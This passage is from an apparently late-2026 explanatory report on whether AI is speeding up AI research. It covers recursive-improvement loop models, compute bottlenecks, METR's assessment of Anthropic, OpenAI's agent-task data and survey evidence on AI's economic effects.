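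The slow part could also be a component of the AI itself. Cunningham and colleagues describe an AI model whose running cost comes from two processes, only one of which AI can help to improve. If each accounts for half the cost, making that one 100 times as efficient cuts the total by just under half. Progress would look very fast for a while, then stall until AI learned to improve the other process, a pattern they call a growth spurt.

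### Can researchers make up for a shortage of computing power?

Experiments are the most widely discussed bottleneck because they use a lot of computing power. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into the final training of models it released, and most of the rest went into experiments. If the number of AI researchers rose 100-fold while the number of chips stayed the same, each researcher would have a hundredth as much computing power for testing ideas.

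They could partly adapt by planning experiments more carefully, running smaller ones or stopping the unpromising ones early. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose that research output *R* depends equally on labour *L* and computing power *K*, with both starting at 1:

*R* = (½*L*^ρ + ½*K*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

At σ = 1 this formula becomes √(*LK*). The table shows what happens when labour grows and computing power doesn't.

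| σ | Output with 100 times the labour | Maximum output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 5.3 times | 16 times |
| 1 | 10 times | no limit |
| 2 | 30 times | no limit |

A small difference in σ has a large effect. When σ is below 1, labour and computing power are complements, and a shortage of computing power eventually stops the acceleration. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for fixed computing power.

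Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of researchers and computing power as the relative price of the two changed between 2014 and 2024. The two were substitutes in their baseline model, but complements in a second model that allowed for the growing size of the leading AI models.

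The disagreement is about how large an experiment has to be. If researchers can learn what they need from small models, more efficient software lets the same chips run a growing number of useful experiments. If they have to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, each experiment takes more computing power as AI advances. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, still called the evidence inconclusive. They suggested asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power or both.

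METR estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, without faster growth in training compute. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes this as evidence against the most extreme view of bottlenecks, on which extra research labour barely helps. But the estimate doesn't test the view that Davidson finds more plausible, that a shortage of computing power will limit research to several times its present speed. In the table, a doubling is compatible with every value of σ above about 0.5.

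Training runs could also cause a bottleneck, because some methods help only large models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a design that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and one 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. If computing power stopped growing, researchers could no longer use methods that work only at the next scale up, and past progress would be a poor guide to what software alone can achieve. Davidson thinks the effect is probably small, because companies likely measure their progress every few months, and the scale of training changes little in that time. Cunningham and colleagues add that researchers may have found so many methods for large models because they expected models to keep growing, and that they would look for other kinds of methods if computing power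 were fixed.

### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues also estimated whether AI's present contribution is large enough for progress to keep accelerating without growth in other inputs. They multiply three quantities:

strength of the loop = *r* × *u* × *c*

The second, *u*, is the proportional increase in research effort from each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The third, *c*, is how many points ECI gains for a given proportional improvement in software. They estimate *c* at about 6.5, so a 1% improvement in software adds about 0.065 points. The loop sustains itself if its strength exceeds 1. With *r* = 1, *u* must exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort per point.

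To estimate the actual value, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In February 2025, AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a model about as recent as Opus 4.8, made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so the strength of the loop is about 0.6.

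Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high because it rests on engineers' own impressions. Their choice of *r* could be too high or too low. Ho's latest estimate implies an *r* of 2.1, which would make the loop's strength about 1.2, enough for the loop to sustain itself. An *r* of 0.4 would make the strength about 0.2.

Naam reached a much lower figure later that September. He calculated that the loop would have to become roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which puts its present strength at about 0.1 to 0.2. His chart of the loop's strength links to the model by Cunningham and colleagues.

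The model gives results in this range if AI speeds up only the human part of research. Suppose salaries are a third of research spending, about the share Epoch found in the cost of developing models. If AI makes staff four times as productive, total research effort rises by a factor of 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. That works out to 2.9% per ECI point and a loop strength of 0.19, so the loop would have to be 5.3 times stronger. If AI only doubles staff productivity, the loop would have to be about 11 times stronger. METR's survey of technical workers in early 2026 found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

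The weakest assumption in calculations like this is that the next ECI point will add as much to research as the last 16 did on average. AI helped researchers little at the start of the period, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the benefit per point to keep rising. They note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The share of spending that goes to labour could also change as companies replace staff time with AI. Naam's result is therefore better evidence about 2026 than about 2028. He says that he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that the debate needs better data.

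Naam also argued that there was no sign yet of runaway acceleration. The November findings about Anthropic weaken this point, and Davidson drew three conclusions from them:

- Each rise in ECI adds much more research labour than Davidson had thought.
- Extra labour adds slightly more to total research effort.
- Extra effort raises ECI slightly more.

Davidson still thought an acceleration could either last or fade. METR (2026) similarly wrote, in a note on the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, that an acceleration might fade for many reasons, but that the evidence for each was too weak for its researchers to rule out a long and rapid one.

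The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is more confident, and in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) he expects superintelligence by 2030. Smith quotes Patel's argument that AI research is much like the mathematics at which AI has become so good, because in both an AI can try a huge number of ideas, combine methods from neighbouring fields and check the results. This describes some research well, such as testing whether a new training method reduces loss, which a program can measure. But the comparison fits the choice of research questions poorly, and in METR's tests models were still weak at designing evaluations.

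### How a weak loop can still produce fast progress

A loop that can't sustain itself still makes progress faster. Suppose that the loop's strength is *s*, and that people improve the software by 1%. The better AI then contributes another *s*%, that improvement contributes *s*²%, and so on. If *s* is below 1, the total is

1 + *s* + *s*² + … = 1/(1 − *s*) per cent

A strength of 0.6 multiplies the original improvement by 2.5. Naam's range of 0.1 to 0.2 adds only 11% to 25%. In either case, progress continues as long as people, money and computing power keep driving it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) makes the same distinction with a "recursive reproduction number", which determines whether the effects of an improvement grow or fade over successive development cycles. Higher research productivity can make AI improve faster even if that number stays below 1.

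Automating research could also produce a large one-time gain. Suppose that *r* is only 0.5, that software efficiency is due to double in the next eight months, and that AI then takes over and multiplies research effort tenfold. The next four doublings take 0.8, 1.6, 3.2 and 6.4 months, so efficiency grows 16-fold in a year, compared with 2.8-fold at the old pace. But each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so the fifth takes more than a year. Training new models would make these gains arrive in fewer, larger steps, and a shortage of chips could make the initial jump smaller.

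If AGI required at most 16 times the software efficiency, it would arrive within that year, even though the loop was already weakening. AGI could also arrive without the loop if growing investment and ordinary research were enough.

The loop could also become self-sustaining without producing AGI, because Burtsev's threshold need not coincide with any particular level of ability. Cunningham and colleagues think progress is more likely to accelerate in narrow, easily checked skills than in broad abilities in the near term. AI might then improve faster and faster at programming and mathematics while remaining unable to do much of the other work people do.

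## Measurements of AI's effect on AI research

AI companies now publish some figures on how much their own models help them build better ones. Some measure how quickly people finish individual tasks, and others measure how much research a company gets done or how quickly its models improve. A large gain in one can accompany a small gain in another. A researcher who writes code ten times as fast may still wait a week for an experiment to finish, and a company that runs twice as many experiments may not learn twice as much from them.

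### Trials with software developers

The most reliable way to find out whether AI makes a task faster is to randomize when people may use it. METR did this in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 tasks from software projects they knew well. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI. They had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still thought it had saved 20%.

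The 19% figure is now out of date, because the developers mostly used models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet to suggest and edit code, and agents that work alone for hours came later. But the gap between what the developers believed and what happened is still a reason to distrust self-reports.

In METR's follow-up trial, developers who returned from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4% less, but either difference could have been chance. METR considered the data unreliable, and *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, reposted by Conffab, explains why. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. They were probably the people it helped most, so METR thinks their absence probably made AI look less useful than it was. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who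 took part, and it could not time tasks properly when a developer ran several agents at once.

As AI becomes more useful, fewer people will agree to work without it, so most of the later evidence consists of self-reports and counts of output. Two such figures are Anthropic's fourfold gain and METR's own twofold gain, and METR (2026) noted in July 2026 that both were published with strong cautions. METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic also found that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the real gain, because it measures quantity rather than quality.

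### Tasks that OpenAI's researchers give to agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) describes an early method for measuring whether agents succeed at the work the company's own researchers give them. OpenAI grouped tasks by how long they would take a person, used an AI classifier to judge whether the agent had succeeded, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people often had to step in, including at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group.

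In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. Results varied widely between kinds of work. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of coding tasks for inference (running a finished model for its users).

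To see how much these differences matter, suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, instructing an agent and checking its work takes half an hour, and the researcher does the whole task by hand if the agent fails.

| Agent's success rate | Researcher's average time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 23% (March average) | 2.8 hours | 1.1 times |
| 25% (inference code) | 2.8 hours | 1.1 times |
| 46% (October average) | 2.1 hours | 1.4 times |
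| 79% (checks on training runs) | 1.1 hours | 2.7 times |

On these assumptions, the share of time that agents saved on such tasks rose from almost zero to nearly a third within seven months. Agents would still be nearly useless for inference code.

The success rates describe only the tasks that researchers chose to give to agents. Researchers who trust newer models may give them harder work, which would hide some of the improvement. They may also stop assigning the kinds of work that agents keep failing at, which would exaggerate the improvement. Tasks with a clear outcome are probably also easier than average, since vague instructions make success hard to achieve and to judge.

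### More activity and more research

OpenAI's researchers use agents far more than they did at the start of 2026. Until June, the agents ran for less total time than the research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices in August and $2,400 by the November report.

Spending and running time are inputs, so they can't show how much research the agents produced. The number of experiments is closer to an output. In August, OpenAI's active experimenters each ran more experiments than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025. However, the company's computing power had also grown a lot, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents. OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to rise more slowly than these figures.

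One reason is that agents make few of the decisions. OpenAI sorted the agents' output by phase of research, from choosing what to work on to reporting the results. Output grew in every phase between January and August, but high-level planning remained a tiny share of the total. Agents did remove some delays. Several teams that held office hours to help colleagues fix broken experiments had fewer visitors, and one team stopped holding them.

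An accidental experiment in August suggests that chips remained scarce. OpenAI tightened security around its Astra models, and in the following week the computing power used for reinforcement learning on those models fell by 59%. Researchers used about 85% of the freed computing power for other projects. If ideas or staff time had been the main limit, more of the chips would probably have stood idle. One week is a short test, but the result fits the view that faster coding alone can speed up research only to a limited extent.

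### Why do benchmarks give much longer horizons?

In his November essay on AI charts, Naam converted models' ECI scores into METR-style time horizons and compared them with the horizons implied by internal data from OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the ECI-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons forecast in *AI 2027* were 111 times as long as OpenAI's and 114 times as long as Google's.

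Naam also estimated that the leading edge of AI had a horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. This implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. An agent at either company could do a ten-minute job reliably enough to be convenient, but researchers could expect it to fail often on much longer jobs.

Naam lists three objections, one of which is that ECI may be the wrong index. The best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, according to Epoch AI, and METR recently estimated that time horizons are growing about tenfold a year. Roughly four ECI points therefore correspond to one doubling of the time horizon. An error in this conversion would have to be about 21 points, or a year and a half of progress, to produce the 33-fold gap by itself. A smaller error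 is plausible, but it would leave most of the gap unexplained.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies, which could well be true. Naam complains that Anthropic has not released comparable data. A better Anthropic model would not change the ratios of 33 and 41, because they compare the two companies' results with benchmark estimates for matching models. It would affect the larger ratios, which use the leading edge of the whole industry.

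The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. METR's tasks all have solutions, whereas a researcher may ask an agent for something that cannot be done, or leave out information it needs. If a fifth of requests were impossible, even a perfect agent could succeed on at most 80%. If just under 19% were impossible, the 80% horizon would be 33 times shorter, assuming a success curve as steep as GPT-5's on METR's tasks.

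OpenAI's results on longer tasks fit this explanation less well. If 19% of requests were impossible and the benchmark horizon were otherwise right, agents should have completed about 72% of three-hour tasks. They completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks. Impossible requests could explain much of the gap at 80% success, but real research also seems harder for agents than tasks designed for automatic scoring.

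Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon lengthened much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. Results on the longer tasks suggest that it isn't. The success rate on those tasks rose from 23% to 46% in seven months, which on GPT-5's curve corresponds to about 1.9 doublings of the horizon, or one every 3.8 months. That is close to METR's estimate of 3.6 months. Agents may have improved quickly at tasks they used to fail while still making occasional mistakes on short ones.

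If internal horizons grow as fast as benchmark horizons, a 33-fold gap means a delay of about 18 months, and the trend towards AI that can do research continues. If Naam is right that internal horizons grow more slowly, the delay keeps getting longer, and models could go on setting benchmark records while people keep most research jobs.

Google's own conclusion is closer to Naam's. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found that some components of AI research were becoming automated, with people still involved, but found no significant acceleration of the process from end to end.

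### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR reached the opposite conclusion about Anthropic. METR staff spent more than 11 weeks at the company between August and October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They held about 15 interviews and studied unpublished data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

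METR used AECI, Anthropic's version of ECI, to compare the rate of progress since October 2025 with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Estimate | Progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same, with other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, but possibly 1.3 or 3 |

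At the central estimate, Anthropic made nearly two years of progress in one year. METR's staff guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If that guess is right and the pace of progress doubled, then without AI's help it would have risen to only about 1.2 times its earlier level. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause of the acceleration.

News reports described the result more broadly. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) said Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's estimate measures ability at well-specified tasks, and METR is uncertain how closely this tracks ability in the wider world. METR also found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although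 researchers saw "signs of life".

Outsiders can't check the main conclusion of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and the report discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which would help most in judging whether the acceleration will last. METR also wrote that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

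The dispute over Anthropic's figures shows how much the private data could matter. The company said publicly in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less confident private version, with a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a speedup of more than twofold plausible. METR calculated that one of the private indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

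METR's access makes its judgement better evidence than a company's own announcement. The judgement is still weaker evidence than a result others can reproduce, particularly on the 80% share, because the information Anthropic withheld includes the reasons for that figure.

### How much faster are the researchers?

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI doubles the rate at which models improve, it must much more than double the speed of the researchers. Cotra did not take part in METR's assessment or see the withheld evidence.

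Models improve through better software and larger training runs. If each normally supplies half the progress and training runs keep growing at the old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for the overall rate of progress to double (½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2). If software normally supplies two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about how large the acceleration is and how much of it AI caused.

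Better software in turn requires both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, software progress is proportional to √(labour × computing power). Labour must then rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times, if computing power stays on its old path. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need more and more help to keep up the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate for late 2026 is a tenfold increase in labour.

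A tenfold gain here means that researchers do everything ten times as fast, including thinking and reading. Anthropic's staff have informally estimated a gain of about 12-fold. The agreement is encouraging, but METR's first trial showed how badly developers can misjudge their own speed. The calculation is more useful for explaining why very large gains in researchers' speed can produce much smaller gains in the finished models.

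Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic probably did not leave computing power for experiments on its old path. Researchers who produce more ideas need more chips to test them, so the company had a strong incentive to supply both. Tadepalli uses a similar formula, in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

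For software to improve 2.5 times as fast without extra computing power, labour would have to rise 5.3-fold. If Anthropic used three times as much computing power for experiments as it otherwise would have, labour would have to rise only 2.2-fold. Tadepalli estimates that allowing for extra experiments brings AI's share of the acceleration below half.

METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, because a company can run many more experiments without making its main training runs grow faster. The weakness is that the evidence is an incentive to buy chips, not a measurement of how many Anthropic used. If Anthropic bought the chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI was still an indirect cause of the acceleration. But this kind of acceleration would fade if the supply of chips stopped growing.

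### A feedback loop or one change in training?

nostalgebraist's explanation, that each company sped up once when it scaled up reinforcement learning, needs no feedback from AI at all. On this view, METR caught Anthropic catching up with OpenAI.

Several facts support this. Epoch AI's trend is 14 points a year for reasoning models and six for other models, so a new training method had already more than doubled the rate of progress at a time when AI gave researchers little help. METR thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the start of Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025. Anthropic also attributed the gains it could identify in Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, to human research. The acceleration shrinks to 1.4 times when METR includes models from every developer, as one would expect if Anthropic had been improving slowly before. METR says the figure could also be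 smaller because it underestimated Anthropic's earlier models or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

Zvi Mowshowitz draws the opposite conclusion from Anthropic's unreleased models in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). He accepts that the public models alone could fit a one-time jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old rate. But the unreleased models don't fit that pattern, and including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 times.

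This is good evidence against a jump alone, but much weaker evidence against nostalgebraist's proposal of a lasting change to a steeper line, because METR did find a steeper line. The forum user dprkay (2026) combined the two ideas in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before matched METR's graph quite well. Allowing ten weeks for researchers to start benefiting from the new model raised the slope to 1.69 times the old one. Some of the apparent doubling could therefore be a single large improvement, combined with a smaller acceleration. Hiring may have contributed too, since two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's assessment mentioned it as an important cause.

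None of these explanations implies a plateau, and they differ mainly in what they predict for 2027. If large-scale reinforcement learning was the main cause, Anthropic's progress should continue at roughly its new rate, or slow down once that training takes up most of the available compute. If AI assistance was the main cause, progress should speed up again with each better model, provided that the gains outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

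dprkay suspects that this has already begun, with progress at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and about twice the old rate only recently. One change in training would not explain two successive increases. But the margins of error are large, and dprkay concedes that the pattern may be noise that happens to match what people already expected.

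## Use of AI in the economy so far

AI companies use AI far more heavily than most other businesses. AI has spread fairly quickly in the rest of the economy, but most firms report no effect on their jobs or productivity. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted such a delay in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), expecting AI to take decades to transform the economy even if the models kept improving quickly.

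### Four stages between research and economic change

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of use, which may require new laws, social norms and ways of organising firms. In slides based on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan matches each stage with the evidence that can be used to measure it.

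| Stage | Example | What slows it down | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Researchers crowd around popular ideas | Benchmarks |
| Innovation | AI code editor | Products have to be reliable as well as capable | Trials of whether a product helps its users |
| Adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Learning curves and safety concerns | Surveys |
| Diffusion | Extreme personalisation | Changes to organisations, laws and norms | Economic statistics |

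The limit on invention is the least convincing of these. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study of 241 academic subjects by Johan Chu and James Evans, who found that it is harder for new ideas to gain recognition in fields that publish more papers. But models have improved greatly even though the transformer has remained the standard design.

Their case is stronger for innovation. DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also learned by trial and improvement, but this took more than two decades on real roads. Mistakes cost money in offices too, and much of what an organisation knows is not written down. Developers may therefore have to repeat the learning in each industry, or even each firm.

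The share of people who use generative AI can overstate how quickly it is being adopted. In August 2024, less than two years after the first mass-market product, 40% of American adults were using generative AI. Personal computers took three years to reach 20%, but they were expensive, while chatbots can be free. Most people also used AI so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

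The main precedent for slow diffusion is the electrification of factories. The economic historian Paul David found that the productivity benefits took nearly 40 years to show up after Edison opened his first central power station. Owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned their factories around production lines, which also meant training workers differently and giving them more autonomy.

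### Why benchmarks are poor guides to usefulness

A test has construct validity if it measures what people take it to measure. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but the exam mostly tests legal knowledge, and lawyers are paid for judgement, such as how to argue a case. Narayanan and Kapoor think this problem is general, because the tasks easiest to score are the least like professional work.

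Their best example is a tool for detecting sepsis made by Epic, a hospital software company. It appeared accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in the test data it was partly predicting sepsis from the fact that treatment had already started.

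For this reason, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer trials in which professionals use a product in realistic conditions. In 2025, such trials usually found modest benefits, mostly from helping people do their jobs rather than replacing them.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor predict

In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of telling AI what to do and checking its work. They also argue that if AGI means AI that can do all economically valuable tasks, the set of tasks it must do keeps changing. Once a machine can do a task cheaply, the task loses value, and people move on to work that machines can't yet do.

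Radiology is one of Narayanan's examples. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outperform them within five years. Official projections now show the profession growing for decades. Narayanan notes in his slides that nobody seems to have identified an ability that explains this, and suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks.

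Narayanan and Kapoor also reject superintelligence as it is usually understood. They think people with good tools already perform about as well as possible in many fields, because the remaining errors come from chance. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander objected that evolution had no reason to make humans as good as possible at forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they meant teams with data and software, whose abilities are not fixed by biology.

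The prediction about forecasting still holds, but barely. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, 2026) reports a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems. The professionals had been well ahead in spring 2025.

### What changed by November 2026

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote little about AI that improves itself. They thought researchers were nowhere near achieving it, and that it wouldn't lead to superintelligence because the main obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside its technical design. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor and colleagues say they take self-improvement seriously, and measuring progress towards it is the first item on the research agenda of STABL, their new non-profit.

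They still expect human and organisational change to determine the pace, but they criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed, citing resistance to self-driving cars as an example.

Narayanan and Kapoor's position therefore does not imply a plateau in AI's abilities, and fast progress on benchmarks does not refute it. They call its core a very weak claim. Their time scale of decades is a bolder claim, which can be tested against economic data.

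### How many businesses and workers use AI

The largest source of data is the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. It has a sample of 1.2 million businesses, and about 200,000 of them receive the survey every two weeks, so each business answers once every 12 weeks (Willison, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, 2026). The results represent all American businesses with employees, except farms (Newsroom America, *Census Bureau Releases New Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data*, 2026).

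In September 2023, 3.7% of US businesses told the Census Bureau they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. That share had reached about 10% by late 2025, when the Bureau began asking about AI use in any business function. The share answering yes to the new question rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. If it kept rising by the same number of percentage points each year, it would reach 50% by about the end of 2029.

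These data have already given one false sign of a plateau. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart that seemed to show AI use falling from about 14% to 12% at companies with at least 250 employees. Under the broader wording, use at companies of that size rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 41% in October. Willison found another change that could affect later results. Since 19 October, because of an executive order, the survey has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", formerly known as AI.

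Other surveys find much higher use. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of their firms were using AI. The Census Bureau counts a two-person shop the same as a bank with thousands of employees, and asks only about the past two weeks. But even the largest firms in its survey were far below 69%, so the wording of the questions and the choice of respondents must matter a great deal.

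The surveys agree more closely on how little people use AI. More than two-thirds of the executives used it regularly, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) reports that 53% of American employees surveyed in the third quarter of 2026 used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily.

### Effects on jobs

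The Census Bureau has twice asked businesses how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months. In the latest round, from November 2025 to February 2026, 2.3% reported an increase, 2.0% a decrease and 95.7% no change. Two years earlier, 94.6% had reported no change. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) found similar answers from small and large firms.

AI had started to replace some tasks, though. Among businesses using AI, 10% said it did something an employee used to do, and 11% said it did something nobody had done before. Among firms where AI had taken over tasks, the share saying it had taken over a large number rose from 2.4% to 7.1%. Since a fifth of firms used AI and a tenth of those said it had taken over tasks, that 7.1% is about one in 700 of all firms.

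A firm that stops hiring because of AI might still report no change, so these answers could miss jobs that were never created. According to Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026), the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected from the pre-pandemic trend. They attribute the gap to a lack of hiring rather than layoffs and suggest AI as a possible cause. AI is unlikely to explain all of it, because white-collar employment began to fall in April 2023, when very few firms used AI. Companies had also hired an unusually large number of office workers just after the pandemic, and interest rates had since risen.

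US employers rarely attribute layoffs to AI. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 such layoffs from May 2023 to October 2026, as Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the more than 1.5 million people US employers normally lay off each month. Goldman also estimated that data-centre projects had raised construction employment 319,000 above its trend, so building AI may so far have created more American jobs than companies have said they cut because of it.

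### Profits, revenue and productivity

In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, the same share as before. McKinsey surveys managers online rather than sampling firms at random, and managers may not know how much AI contributed to profit. The lack of change is still notable because AI use was rising.

AI companies' revenue has grown much faster. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, but made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Fortune reported that by the end of November its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year and had hardly grown for two months. Customers evidently find the products worth paying for, but $50 billion is less than 0.2%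 of annual American output, and many of the customers are abroad.

A simple calculation shows why national productivity statistics can't yet settle much. The gain from AI is roughly

share of working hours spent using AI × share of that time saved

Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate that using AI for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours raised labour productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%, which implies that AI saved a quarter of those hours. If everyone used AI for 1.5 hours of a 40-hour week, as executives do, the same rate of saving would raise productivity by about 0.9%, or 0.3 percentage points a year if spread over three years. An effect this small would be very hard to see, because American productivity growth averaged about 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019 and often changed by more than a point from one year to the next.

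Nine in ten of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported that AI had no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years, while their employees expected it to increase employment by 0.5%. The effects the executives forecast are far from transformative, but they made their forecast before the strongest models of 2026 came out.

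### Can AI complete paid work?

Exam scores have risen much faster than any of these economic measures. The technology publication Every (2026) reported in May that the best models' scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of graduate-level reasoning, had risen from low single digits to about 44% in a year. Tests based on samples of real work should be a better guide, but their results depend on how much of the job they include.

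OpenAI's GDPval uses tasks from 44 occupations. Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. When OpenAI introduced the test in September 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional on just under half of the tasks. Three months later OpenAI reported 71% for GPT-5.2. In October 2025 the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had been paid to do. The best agent completed 2.5% of them to a standard a client would accept.

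The two results date from almost the same time, but GDPval tasks are usually shorter and include all the necessary information, while the freelance projects often required days of work and many file types. Both predate the models of late 2026, so neither measures what AI can do now. More recent tests, such as Epoch AI's trial of its own office work, show real but incomplete competence.

METR's *Notes* describe a March 2026 study in which project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October, therefore grades changes on whether a maintainer would accept them. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest score in Anthropic's comparison (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). An experienced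 programmer can save a lot of time with such a model, but still has to find the half of its work that isn't good enough.

### Has AI sped up discovery?

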